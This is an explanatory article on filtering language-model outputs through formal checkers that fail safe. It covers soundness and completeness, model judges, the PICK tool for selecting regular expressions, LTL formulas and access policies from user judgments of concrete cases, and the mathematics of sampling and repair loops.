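# Filtering language-model outputs against formal specifications and failing safe

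## Proposing, checking and withholding: the basic scheme

A large language model is a program that has been trained on a large amount of text and answers requests by producing text. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are right, and it can give different answers to the same request. Filtering against a formal specification lets people use such a model without trusting it. The model proposes answers, and a separate program checks each one against conditions stated precisely in advance. The system releases a proposal only if it meets all the conditions. If none does, the system withholds its answer or falls back on something its builders already know to be safe.

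For language models, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) gave an early statement of the idea: the model guesses plans and external critics vet them. Stripped of detail, the procedure looks like this:

```
given: request x, specification φ, number of tries n

S ← empty set
repeat n times:
    y ← model(x)                   draw a candidate
    if checker(x, y) = pass:       test it against φ(x, y)
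        add y to S
if S is not empty:
    release one member of S
else:
    the result is ⊥; run fallback(x)
```

A candidate is an output that the model has proposed but the system has not yet released. A commitment is a condition, precise enough to check, that an acceptable output must meet. The commitments in force make up the specification, and φ(x, y) means that output y meets all of them for request x. The checker is the program that decides whether φ(x, y) holds. Candidates that pass the check are called survivors, and S is the set of survivors. If S is empty, the result is written ⊥ and the system uses its fallback, which is to refuse, ask a person, or run a backup already shown to be safe.

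### An example with dates

Suppose a developer wants a pattern that accepts valid dates in the form dd-mm-yyyy and nothing else. The output should be a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings that programs use to test what people type into forms. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, put a request like this to GPT-5 in September 2025. The first pattern that came back tested only the layout, and it had the month in front. With the day moved to the front it reads:

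`^(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(\d{4})$`

The signs `^` and `$` mark the beginning and end of the string, the vertical bar means "or", square brackets match any one of the characters inside them, and `\d{4}` matches four digits. The pattern therefore accepts any day from 01 to 31 with any month from 01 to 12 and any four-digit year, including dates that do not exist, such as 31-02-2026. In an ordinary year there are seven of these: 29, 30 and 31 February, and the 31st of April, June, September and November.

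Two conditions are enough to catch this. The pattern must accept no string that is not a real date in the required form, and it must accept every string that is. "Real date" also needs a definition, such as any day of the Gregorian calendar from year 0001 to year 9999, which gives 3,652,059 strings. The candidate above meets the second condition but breaks the first, because it accepts 31-02-2026. A pattern that accepted only 01-01-2026 would meet the first condition but break the second.

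When the researchers asked GPT-5 to handle date validity as well, it returned a much longer pattern that rejects 31-02-2026 but, as printed, accepts 15-99-2026. One fragment begins `0[1-9]|1\d|2[0-8]-`. The bars separate whole alternatives, so any two digits starting with 1 count as a complete match, and no `$` requires the string to end there. Software that requires the pattern to match the whole string would reject 15-99-2026, but also the valid date 15-01-2026. Few developers would spot these problems by reading the pattern. Prasad and colleagues note that the same regular expression can mean different things under different tools, so a careful specification must also identify the tool that will run the pattern.

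### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A checker returns a verdict of pass, fail or unknown. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, checks figures that AI agents report from company accounts. It accepts a figure when the evidence supports it on every applicable test, rejects it when it can prove a violation, and abstains when it can establish neither. An unknown verdict is not evidence that the candidate is bad, but the scheme above treats it like a fail because only a pass leads to release.

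A checker is sound if it never passes a candidate that violates the specification, and complete if it never turns away a candidate that meets it:

- sound: if checker(x, y) = pass, then φ(x, y) holds
- complete: if φ(x, y) holds, then checker(x, y) = pass

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a checker that always answers "fail" is sound and one that always answers "pass" is complete. A checker that tried each date pattern on a few hundred sample strings would be complete but unsound, because a wrong pattern could give the right result on every sample. For ordinary regular expressions, a program can decide whether two patterns accept exactly the same strings, so a checker for the date example can have both properties. In more expressive languages, a checker often cannot have both, and builders then usually give up completeness.

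The guarantee depends only on the checker's soundness. A sound checker passes a candidate only if φ(x, y) holds, and the system releases only candidates that pass, so every released candidate meets the specification. This is true even if the model is poor, although a poor model makes empty results more frequent.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested this division of labour on models that are now old. GPT-4o alone produced a correct itinerary for 8.3% of 180 travel requests. When critics checked each itinerary and sent the errors they found back to the model, for up to ten rounds, the share rose to 23.9%. For the remaining 76.1%, no candidate passed, so the system had no itinerary to release.

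### Notations for commitments

Regular expressions describe strings. Other kinds of output need other notations.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses commitments about behaviour over time. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, a sequence of states. G means "always" and F means "now or later", so the formula G(r → F(b)) means that whenever the red light (r) is on, the blue light (b) is on then or later.

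An access-control policy takes a request consisting of a subject, an action and a resource, and returns a decision such as permit or deny. For example, a school gradebook's policy determines whether a teaching assistant may grade a submitted assignment. Rules can conflict when one person has two roles, such as teaching assistant and student.

A precondition is what must be true before a piece of program code runs. If it is true, the postcondition must be true afterwards. For whole-number division of positive numbers, the precondition is that the divisor is not zero. The postcondition is that the quotient times the divisor, plus a remainder smaller than the divisor, equals the number being divided.

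An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a set of logical and arithmetical constraints and searches for values that satisfy them all. It returns "sat" if it finds some, "unsat" if it can prove there are none, and sometimes "unknown". A program can check a commitment by giving the solver the commitment's negation, in which case "unsat" means that no counterexample exists. Guan and colleagues use the solver Z3 to test whether a reported figure agrees with its inputs and the prescribed formula.

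In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a person or another program writes a proof in a formal language, and a core component checks every step. A language model can safely write such proofs because the checker rejects wrong ones. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) therefore treats a model as a prover that returns either a proof or nothing and has zero chance of returning a valid proof of a false statement.

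### Trained classifiers and model judges

Many filters on language models use a trained classifier instead of a specification. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The classifier then scores each new output from the language model, and the system blocks any output whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Nobody can point to a rule that a blocked output broke. The classifier's error rate on test examples helps estimate how often it will err on similar inputs, but is of little use for unusual ones. A classifier trained on dates might well let 31-02-2026 through, since it resembles the valid dates 31-01-2026 and 31-03-2026.

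A model judge is a second language model that reads the output together with written instructions and generates a verdict. Even if the instructions repeat the specification word for word, the verdict is generated text, and no stated procedure connects it to the specification. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recount an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. A rule-based validator found 45 of the plans invalid, and GPT-4 accepted 38 of those.

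Newer judges do better but are still not dependable. Much of the evidence comes from judges that compare two answers rather than pass or fail one, but the instability is relevant to both tasks. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave each judge the same comparisons fifty times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against that judge's own majority. The judges were two small, older OpenAI models and the pairs were deliberately close, so the figure is probably near the high end. Even a consistent judge is not necessarily correct, since one that always prefers the first answer is perfectly repeatable, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out.

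Guan and colleagues compared fixed rules with a model judge. On answers that they could check against figures filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the rules decided 97.0% of cases correctly and the judge 58.0%, excluding abstentions. The gap in precision was smaller where the only evidence was a passage and a table, and the rules abstained more often than the judge. Their system also relies on a language model to extract the figures and reporting periods before the rules are applied, and a wrongly extracted period can cause the rules to give a wrong verdict.

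So a checker's advantage depends on having something definite to check against. Nobody has a formula for whether a letter of condolence is tactful, and a judge or a classifier may be the only automatic filter available for conditions like that.

### Ancestry in program synthesis

The scheme comes from program synthesis, the attempt to have computers write programs from a statement of what the programs should do. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, wrote that statement as a relation R(x, y) that is true when y is a correct output for input x. For sorting, R(x, y) is true if y contains the same elements as x in increasing order. Green remarked that such a test is often much easier to write than the program, and that a problem without an effective test for its solution is not yet well defined.

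Green's theorem prover, QA3, could use the relation to check a given output, compute an output, verify a finished program or write a new one. It could return yes, no or "no proof found", the last when a search ran out of time or space. QA3 wrote a program that sorts two numbers but could not write a general sorting program in reasonable time, although Green found the required proof by hand. In the same year, *PROW* (Waldinger and Lee, 1969) presented a system that turned specifications in formal logic into LISP programs. Both systems extracted programs from proofs, so nothing untrusted entered the process, but they could write only programs whose proofs they could find.

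Counterexample-guided synthesis separates proposing programs from checking them. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues let a programmer write a partial program with holes in it and a separate specification, then used a search to fill the holes. The search could consider every possible completion because a verifier "filters out" the wrong ones. As Solar-Lezama explains in *Program sketching* (2012), the method starts with a single random input and proposes a program that is right for that input. The verifier then looks for an input on which the program goes wrong, and the next proposal has to handle that one too. On the encryption standard AES, the method found more than 1,024 numerical constants after analysing only 600 candidates. The guarantee covers only inputs up to a fixed size.

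Replacing the search with a language model gives a system close to the one that Gundawar and colleagues tested. In the date example, the system would send 31-02-2026 back to the model as part of the next prompt. In proof-carrying code, a related idea from the 1990s, the untrusted party supplies a proof along with the program. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a current version of the basic scheme, a model proposes mathematical certificates. The system accepts a certificate only when, for each required condition, either an SMT solver has returned "unsat" or Lean has checked a proof. The conditions stay fixed during the search for proofs.

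### Three questions that decide whether the scheme works

A specification is too loose if it admits outputs the user does not want, and too strict if it rejects outputs the user does want. If the developer's form asks for dates of birth, the two commitments above are both too loose and too strict, because they admit a pattern that accepts 31-12-2090 and reject one that excludes future dates. No checker can detect this mismatch, because the user's intent includes things the request left unsaid. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, holds that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, which is why Prasad and colleagues built PICK, a tool that asks users about concrete cases.

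The checker is also a program and can be wrong. If it counted 2100 as a leap year, it would pass a pattern that accepts 29-02-2100. It usually relies on other programs too. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), most systems that verify model-written code accept the solver's answers without checking them. The paper's approach instead uses separately verified programs to check the certificate that the solver issues with each answer.

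Whether withholding an output is safe depends on the application. A developer who gets no date pattern can write one by hand. But withholding the next command from a moving robot does not stop it, so the system needs a second controller ready to take over.

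## A complete example: choosing a formula by judging concrete cases

The date example came with a specification, with two conditions and a definition of a real date. Often nobody has written one, and the only record of what a developer wanted is the sentence they gave the model to get a pattern. PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout), which Prasad and colleagues built at Brown University, handles this by asking the user about concrete cases. Instead of reading formulas, the user says whether 31-02-2026, for example, should count as a date, and the tool eliminates formulas that disagree too often with the user's answers.

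The regular-expression version runs as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. For their experiments, the researchers also built versions for LTL formulas and access-control policies. A case is a string for regular expressions, a trace for LTL formulas and an access request for access-control policies.

### The steps of a run

```
given: request x

C ← about four formulas proposed by the model for x
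merge formulas in C that accept exactly the same cases
repeat:
    show the user two cases on which formulas in C disagree
    the user marks each case accept, reject or unsure
    update the votes of every candidate
    remove from C every candidate with two downvotes
until C is empty, or C has one member with at least one upvote
```

PICK starts with several candidate formulas because a single formula would give the user nothing to compare. The candidates can come from different models, from repeated requests to one model, or from deliberately altering one formula. The default is about four candidates. More would add variety but could tire the user.

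The tool merges candidates that differ only in spelling. For instance, the patterns `aa*` and `a+` both match one or more a's, so no string could distinguish them. The tool treats them as one candidate but keeps both spellings, and the user can choose the more readable one at the end.

Next, PICK computes the cases. Suppose two candidates remain. A is the layout-only date pattern from earlier, and B accepts only real dates. A accepts everything B accepts and more, so the tool shows one string that both accept, such as 15-01-2026, and one that only A accepts, such as 31-02-2026. If each candidate accepted something the other rejected, the tool would show one string that only A accepts and one that only B accepts. With more than two candidates, it goes through the pairs and looks for strings that the user hasn't seen yet and that one candidate in the pair accepts and the other rejects.

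The search stops after about a second, even if a better question might exist. Other researchers have worked on finding the most informative question, but Prasad and colleagues doubt that this helps much when people misjudge cases or are unsure. The most informative string can also be a poor question for a person. For example, 10-10-2012 might separate two patterns well, but unlike 22-04-2012, it doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. PICK therefore also asks the model to suggest cases, and users can add or edit cases themselves.

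The tool shows cases in pairs because, according to research on perceptual learning, people notice fine differences more easily when they see similar things side by side. It also asks users to recognise good cases rather than invent them. An earlier tool for regular expressions, REGAE, relied on users to supply examples, which is harder. That approach would also help little with a pattern that matches the countries of North America, since the user would have to list them all.

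Each judgment affects every candidate, including those that played no part in generating the case:

| User's judgment | Candidate accepts the case | Candidate rejects the case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | upvote | downvote |
| Reject | downvote | no vote |
| Unsure | no vote | no vote |

A candidate gets no upvote for rejecting a case that the user also rejects. Otherwise, a candidate could win without matching anything the user wanted, and even a pattern that matched no strings would do well.

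### What the formal language must allow

Let L(f) be the set of cases that a formula f accepts. To find a case that A accepts and B rejects, PICK needs a member of L(A) ∩ ¬L(B), the set of cases that are in L(A) but not in L(B). These sets are often infinite, so PICK cannot check the cases one at a time. It has to construct a formula for the difference, in the same language as A and B, and work with that. This is always possible only if the language is closed under negation and intersection, meaning that for any formula there is another that accepts exactly the cases the first rejects, and for any two formulas there is one that accepts exactly the cases both accept.

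Merging also requires a procedure that can always decide whether two formulas are equal, meaning that L(A) ∩ ¬L(B) and L(B) ∩ ¬L(A) are both empty. Without one, the tool could search forever for a string that separates two equal formulas. Finally, the tool must produce a case from any non-empty difference quickly, because a user is waiting.

Regular expressions meet all these requirements. LTL does too. Its traces are infinite, but each one that PICK shows ends in a repeating cycle, so a short diagram can represent it. Access-control policies need an extra assumption because they refer to classes such as "faculty", which can have any number of members. The researchers therefore limit the numbers of people and resources, which is common practice because most members of a class are interchangeable. A SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, can then find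 the differences.

According to Prasad and colleagues' documentation, a programmer who adapts the published code to a new language has to supply three operations: testing whether a formula accepts a case, testing whether two formulas are equivalent, and generating a case that one formula accepts and the other rejects. The vote-counting code stays the same.

The cases must also be easy for a person to judge, and they can stay easy as the formulas grow. A policy may be hundreds of lines long, but a request still consists of one subject, one action and one resource, with their attributes. In the studies, traces of two or three states were enough to separate the long LTL formulas.

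SQL, the standard language for querying databases, meets neither requirement. No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether the results of one always contain those of the other. A user also has to compare a query's result with the underlying tables to judge it. APEL, another system that asks users about examples, avoids the first problem by using a database fixed in advance. Its users still had trouble judging results from fairly small databases, especially when the query involved aggregates such as totals.

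### The "Unix filepaths" run

Prasad and colleagues illustrate the voting with a request for a pattern that matches Unix file paths. The model proposes four patterns, R1 to R4. Each table entry gives a pattern's upvotes, then its downvotes, after the judgment in that row.

| Round | String | Judgment | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` | accept | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
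| 1 | `../a/` | accept | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | `/a` | accept | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| 2 | `//` | reject | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |

The first string is a path that starts from the root of the file system. R1 and R4 match it and get an upvote each, while R2 and R3 do not match and get a downvote each. The second string is a path that starts from the directory above the current one. R2 and R4 match it and get an upvote each. R1 and R3 do not match and get a downvote each, and R3 is eliminated because this is its second.

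PICK now looks for strings that separate R1, R2 and R4. The user accepts `/a`, which R1 and R4 match but R2 does not, so PICK eliminates R2. The user then rejects `//`, which only R1 matches, and this downvote eliminates R1. R4 remains, with three upvotes and no downvotes, and becomes the result.

R3 receives a third downvote after being eliminated. The tool keeps counting because users can change earlier judgments, which may bring an eliminated candidate back.

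A systems programmer might have accepted `//` in the last judgment, because Linux treats it as another way of writing the root directory. R1 and R4 would then have tied, with three upvotes and one downvote each, and the run would have gone to a third round. Whether the pattern should match `//` depends on what the user needs it for.

### Why a survivor can contradict the user

Eliminating a candidate takes two downvotes, so a candidate with one downvote can still win. The user would then receive a formula that disagrees with one of their answers.

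The rule protects against slips. Suppose the user in the filepaths run had rejected `/a/a` by mistake. If one downvote were enough to eliminate a candidate, R1 and R4 would have dropped out immediately. Accepting `../a/` would then have eliminated R3, leaving R2, which does not match `/a`, as the result. With a threshold of two, R4 would have had only one downvote and could still have won, even though it matches a string the user marked as wrong.

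The researchers chose the threshold after trying values of one and two in pilot rounds of their regular-expression study. With a threshold of one, a large share of participants eliminated every candidate. Raising it to two reduced that share by 27% on average, and by 4% to 52% on individual problems.

Raising the threshold above one weakens PICK's guarantee. Let the specification φ(x, y) require the formula y to accept every case the user accepted and reject every case the user rejected. PICK can test this exactly, because it can always determine whether a formula accepts a given case. With a threshold of one, every survivor meets all of the user's judgments, so the checker is sound with respect to them. With a higher threshold k, a survivor may violate up to k − 1 judgments, so PICK is no longer a strict filter.

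How much this matters depends on which judgment the surviving policy contradicts. If the user made that judgment by mistake, the contradiction is welcome. But the user may have deliberately rejected a student's request to grade their own assignment. A policy that permits that request could still be selected if it matched all the other judgments. Users can change the threshold, and a cautious user could also check the selected policy against their past judgments before using it.

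The patterns `a*` and `a+` differ only on the empty string, which `a*` matches. No other case could produce a second downvote, so with a fixed threshold of two the run would never end. PICK therefore lowers the threshold to the number of cases that separate the candidates. Here that number is one, so a single mistaken judgment can decide the outcome.

### When no candidate survives

A run can also eliminate everything. Prasad and colleagues give three causes:

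- The user misjudged cases by accident.
- The model proposed no correct formula, either because it made a mistake or because the request was poor.
- The user had not settled what they wanted, and their judgments conflict with the request or with each other.

For example, a user who asked for dates in one fixed order might accept both 13-04-2026 and 04-13-2026. No pattern that enforces a single order can match both dates. Contradictory judgments can lead to an empty result, or they can leave several candidates in place so that the run continues without settling on one.

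The user cannot tell from the vote counts alone which cause is responsible. PICK therefore keeps all past judgments on the screen, where the user may notice a mistake and correct it. If the judgments look right, the next step is to revise the request.

PICK keeps the user's earlier judgments, so the user doesn't have to start again, and applies them to each new candidate as soon as the model proposes it. It drops a new pattern that fails on two old cases before the user has to judge anything else. The tool also sends the judgments to the model along with the revised request. The model's new candidates may still contradict them, but the automatic recheck catches any that do. Counterexample-guided synthesis uses a similar loop, with a verifier in place of the person.

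The researchers found this reuse "immensely valuable" when working with the tool, but it also carries mistakes forward. If the user once rejected a good case by accident, every correct candidate in every later round starts with one downvote, and one more mistaken judgment will eliminate it. Judgments can also go out of date when the user changes their mind, so the old list is worth reviewing whenever the user revises the request.

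### Judgments as a specification

*Human Judgment as a Specification* (Brown PLT Blog, 2026) treats each judgment as a commitment by the user. An empty result means that nothing the model proposed could satisfy those commitments, and the Brown research group considers it better to know this than to use a wrong pattern.

PICK follows the basic scheme of proposing and checking, but the user builds the specification during the run, one case at a time. By the end of the filepaths run, the user has required the pattern to match `/a/a`, `../a/` and `/a`, and not to match `//`.

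The user's judgments provide a second statement of what they want, which ordinary synthesis lacks. Verification finds errors because people state the desired property separately from the program, and the two can disagree. In synthesis, the program comes from the specification, so a mistake in the specification passes into the program. As Prasad and colleagues point out, a method that is correct by construction is also incorrect by construction. With the judgments, a formula that follows a badly phrased request can fail because it contradicts them. They are equally useful for programs that synthesise formulas without a language model, and would remain useful with a better model, because even that model could not determine which date order an ambiguous request meant.

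A handful of judgments, however, is a very loose specification. A pattern that matched only the three accepted strings would meet all four commitments from the filepaths run but be useless. PICK avoids such patterns because the model proposes plausible ones for the request. The judgments then select among them, so the quality of the result depends on both the proposals and the judgments.

PICK can also miss a mistake that all the candidates share, because it looks for cases that some candidates accept and others reject. If a developer needs dates of birth and all four patterns accept future dates, comparing the patterns will not bring up 31-12-2090. The developer could add that string, or the model could suggest it. PICK can also continue after one candidate has won, showing cases that the winner accepts and cases that it rejects. That would probably reveal this mistake, because about four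 fifths of the dates between the years 0001 and 9999 lie in the future, so an even sample would soon include one.

Rarer mistakes would probably stay hidden. For example, a pattern that treats every fourth year as a leap year accepts more than 3.6 million real dates in that range and 75 that do not exist, such as 29-02-2100. A user who did see 29-02-2100 might also accept it, since the rule about century years is easy to forget, and that wrong judgment would then become part of the specification.

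### How the researchers tested PICK

Prasad and colleagues recruited participants with programming experience through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Those in the regular-expression study also had to know something about regular expressions, and the others had to be familiar with Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

The studies of regular expressions and access control each had three groups of 50 participants. The control group read a list of candidates and either chose one, answered that none was correct, or said they were unsure. The second group used PICK with the candidates visible, and the third used it with the candidates hidden. An answer counted as correct if the participant ended with the right formula or, when the list did not contain it, eliminated every candidate.

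The tool was an earlier version of PICK. It required a winner to have four upvotes instead of one, and it did not yet have the adjustable elimination threshold. In the regular-expression study, it also chose cases less efficiently, so participants had to judge more of them.

The researchers fixed the descriptions and the candidates beforehand, so participants did not write their own requests. They told participants in the regular-expression study to follow the stated description rather than an intuitive reading of it, according to the documentation by Prasad and colleagues. The studies therefore measure how well people recognise a formula that fits a given description, but not whether PICK helps people express what they privately want, which is the tool's main purpose.

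The researchers left badly worded requests out of the studies because it was unclear how to score the answers, and because a request that seemed poor to them might not have seemed poor to participants. No one in the studies revised a request and had old judgments reapplied. The researchers did not compare PICK with other tools that use examples, and they did not report how long participants took because they could not tell who had been doing something else during that time.

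| Problem | Control | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden | Significant gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abWords | 22% | 60% | 72% | both groups |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% | hidden only |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% | both groups |
| VarNames | 50% | 58% | 58% | neither |
| Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% | both groups |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% | visible only |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% | neither |

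The first four rows are regular expressions and the last three are access-control policies. Both PICK groups scored higher than the control group on every problem. But the table contains fourteen such comparisons, and after a strict correction for that number, only the gains on abWords and Dates would remain significant.

### Regular expressions

In the abWords problem, participants had to choose a pattern for words made of the letters a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. The correct pattern was `((a|b)b)+(a|b)?`. In the control group, 19 of the 50 participants instead chose `((a|b)b)+`, which looks right but matches only words of even length. PICK searches for words that expose mistakes like this, such as "aba", which fits the description but doesn't match the shorter pattern.

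In the Dates problem, none of the four candidates was correct. Only 13 people in the control group said so, while 32 chose one of the wrong patterns. The most popular choice, with 19 votes, allowed 31 days in April, June, September and November but only 30 in January and the other long months, so it accepted 04/31/2026 and rejected 01/31/2026. People could easily have judged either date, but the mistake was hard to see in a pattern more than a hundred characters long. Experience did not help much. Of the 13 members of the control group who said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions, none got both abWords and Dates right.

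The Dates result needs some caution because the correct outcome was to eliminate every candidate. Anything that made people more likely to do that, including careless judging, would have raised the score. This cannot fully explain PICK's performance, since participants using it also did much better on abWords, where eliminating every candidate was wrong.

On VarNames, the difference of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. The problem asked for variable names that start with a letter or an underscore and continue with any number of letters, digits or underscores. One wrong candidate differed from the correct pattern only on names made entirely of underscores, such as `__`. The description allows these names, but they look odd. A participant who rejected two of them would have eliminated the correct pattern, so concrete cases help only if people judge them correctly.

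Seeing the candidates made no significant difference on any problem. Still, 44 of the 50 participants in each PICK group said that seeing them was, or would have been, useful. The released tool lets the user choose whether to see them.

### Access control

The three policies covered financial and legal documents (Accounting), a school gradebook (Grading), and firewalls and servers (Technology). A model wrote each policy from a description, and the researchers reviewed it and adopted it as the correct answer. They then altered each policy to make three wrong candidates. One permitted more requests, one permitted fewer, and one permitted some additional requests but refused some that the correct policy permitted.

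The study used short policies because a control group could not have compared long ones by reading. PICK's advantage might be greater with the much longer policies that organisations use, but the study did not test this. The prototype took several seconds to compute each case, so the researchers prepared the cases in advance and participants never had to wait.

Every problem in this study had a correct candidate, so every empty result was wrong. Only a few people in the control group rejected all the policies, while participants in each PICK group were two to four times as likely to do so. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test whether it was statistically significant, but it shows a weakness of the method. A participant had to misjudge at least two cases to eliminate the correct policy, and people have more chances to do that when they judge more cases.

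Prasad and colleagues also see an advantage in the empty result. A control participant who went wrong usually ended up with a policy close to the correct one, which might permit a forbidden request for months before anyone noticed. A PICK user with an empty result knows immediately that something is wrong. Still, false empty results waste time and could lead a user to rewrite a good request when the fault was in the judgments. The researchers suggest the thresholds may need to change. A higher elimination threshold would produce fewer false empty results, but it would also let a surviving candidate contradict more of the user's answers.

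### Linear temporal logic

For LTL, the researchers used two earlier studies, P23 and FM24, in which people trained in the logic wrote formulas for short English descriptions. Many of them wrote incorrect formulas, which the researchers gave PICK as candidates along with the correct ones. Fifty new participants, who did not need to know LTL, then used PICK with the formulas hidden and judged traces of red, green and blue lights turning on and off.

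One problem, RedBlue, asked for the formula from earlier, G(r → F(b)), which means that whenever red is on, blue is on then or later. A common mistake is to leave out the G. The formula r → F(b) requires blue only if red is on in the first state, so it is true of a trace in which red first comes on in the second state and blue never does. People who know some LTL can miss this because they read the G into the formula. But a person looking at the lights can see that red came on and blue did not follow.

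Over three problems, the novices were correct in 84 of 150 attempts, or 56%. The trained participants had been correct in 43% of attempts in P23 and 44% in FM24. Most of the novices' advantage came from one problem, RedOnce, in which red had to be on in exactly one state, and their odds of being correct were about six times those of the trained groups. On RedOnOff, in which red had to go off and stay off, the differences were small. On RedBlue, the novices did worse than both trained groups, but Prasad and colleagues report that neither difference was statistically significant.

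The researchers also tested whether the novices were at most ten percentage points worse than the trained participants in two earlier studies. The pooled results supported this for both studies. Taken separately, the RedOnce results supported it for both, the RedOnOff results only for P23, and the RedBlue results for neither.

The two groups also had different tasks. The trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices judged cases until the tool had narrowed down a list that contained the correct formula. The comparison suggests that someone who cannot read a formula can often help select the right one if the model has proposed it. Because the tasks differed, it does not show that novices understand LTL as well as trained people do.

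Participants who reached the correct formula needed a manageable number of judgments: a median of 8 for the problem with three candidates, 16 for the one with seven, and 14 for the one with nine. More candidates do not necessarily require many more judgments, because a single judgment can count against several candidates at once.

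## Generating candidates and the chance that one passes

Like the novices in the LTL study, a checker can only select from what the model proposes. Developers have three main ways to get a passing candidate. They can generate more candidates, send the checker's error messages back to the model to correct its output, or restrict the model while it writes so that it never finishes an output that breaks a rule.

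### Independent sampling

Let p be the chance that a single candidate passes the checker on a given request. If the system draws N candidates independently, each fails with chance 1 − p, and they all fail with chance (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one passes is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each candidate independently has a p = 0.05 chance of passing, the chance that at least one of N = 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Reaching 95% takes 59 candidates. When p is small, the number needed for 95% is roughly 3/p, so a model that passes half as often needs about twice as many.

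The basic scheme draws all its candidates before releasing one. If it would choose at random among those that pass the filter, it can instead stop at the first one that passes and be right just as often. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) simulated this on programming-contest problems and found that stopping early gave about the same success rate and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

The checker also affects p. Suppose a candidate is right with chance c, and a sound but incomplete checker passes right candidates with chance τ. Then p = cτ. A checker that rejects half of the right candidates doubles the number of tries needed, which may be acceptable. But if it rejects all of them, p is zero however good the model is. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) mentioned this possibility in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* but were unsure whether it happened in practice.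 It does, at least when models write the checkers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), depending on the model, 87.9% to 96.0% of wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every test case for their task, right or wrong.

### Why an average pass rate misleads

The formula applies to one request with its own p, but developers often know only the average p over many requests. Suppose p is 0.1 for half of the requests and 0 for the other half. Fifty tries will succeed on nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the overall success rate is about 50%, and more tries can't raise it above that. Putting the average p of 0.05 into the formula gives 92%, which is far too high.

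Using the average p across tasks in 1 − (1 − p)^N never underestimates the average success rate. Equal increases in p add less to the result as p rises, so easy tasks raise the average less than hard tasks lower it.

Iyengar found a similar gap in real data from an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On average, the model solved a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would succeed within ten tries 96% of the time. Calculating from each problem's own success rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

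A model that almost never solves a problem may still solve it after enough attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem and found many problems that the model solved only rarely. With enough samples, according to Iyengar, the share of MATH problems with at least one right answer reached 98%. But without a checker to identify the right answers, choosing the most common answer to each problem gave the right one only about 43% of the time.

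Models tend to fail on the same tasks, which limits the benefit of adding a second model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have added about 5 percentage points, but it added 1.6. Software agents show the same pattern, with all 175 systems that developers had submitted to the benchmark SWE-bench Verified failing on the same 26 of its 500 programming issues.

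Failed tries are also evidence that a task is impossible. In the half-and-half example, the chance of this rises from 50% to 74% after ten failures and to more than 99% after fifty, which matters when deciding whether to keep trying.

### Repair with the checker's error messages

Independent sampling discards the reason a candidate failed. A repair loop gives it to the model and asks for a corrected version.

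How many rounds will this take? Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, proposed a mathematical model for programs that have to pass a formal verifier. It has four stages:

1. Code generation: the language model writes the program.
2. Compilation: a compiler tests whether the program is well formed.
3. Invariant synthesis: the system looks for loop invariants, which are statements that hold before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Verifiers need them to reason about loops.
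4. SMT solving: a solver tries to prove that the program meets its specification.

Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. After a success the process moves to the next stage, and after a failure it repeats the current one. A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the four stages take an average of 4/δ attempts. That is 13.3 attempts for δ = 0.3, 8 for δ = 0.5 and 5 for δ = 0.8. As long as δ is above zero, the process finishes with probability 1.

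The paper also gives the average as 4/δ − 3 in one place, but this does not fit the same process because, for δ = 1, it would mean completing four stages in one attempt.

The average is a poor time limit. The process is unfinished after k attempts if at most three of them succeeded, so:

P(more than k attempts) = Σ C(k, i) δ^i (1 − δ)^(k − i), summed over i = 0, 1, 2, 3

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of k. With δ = 0.5, 36% of runs need more than the average of eight attempts, and about 1% need more than sixteen. Dantas and colleagues give a simpler bound, a constant times (1 − δ)^k, but it is too low. For δ = 0.5 and k = 4, the bound is at most 50%, while the true chance of needing more than four attempts is 94%, because finishing in four takes four successes in a row.

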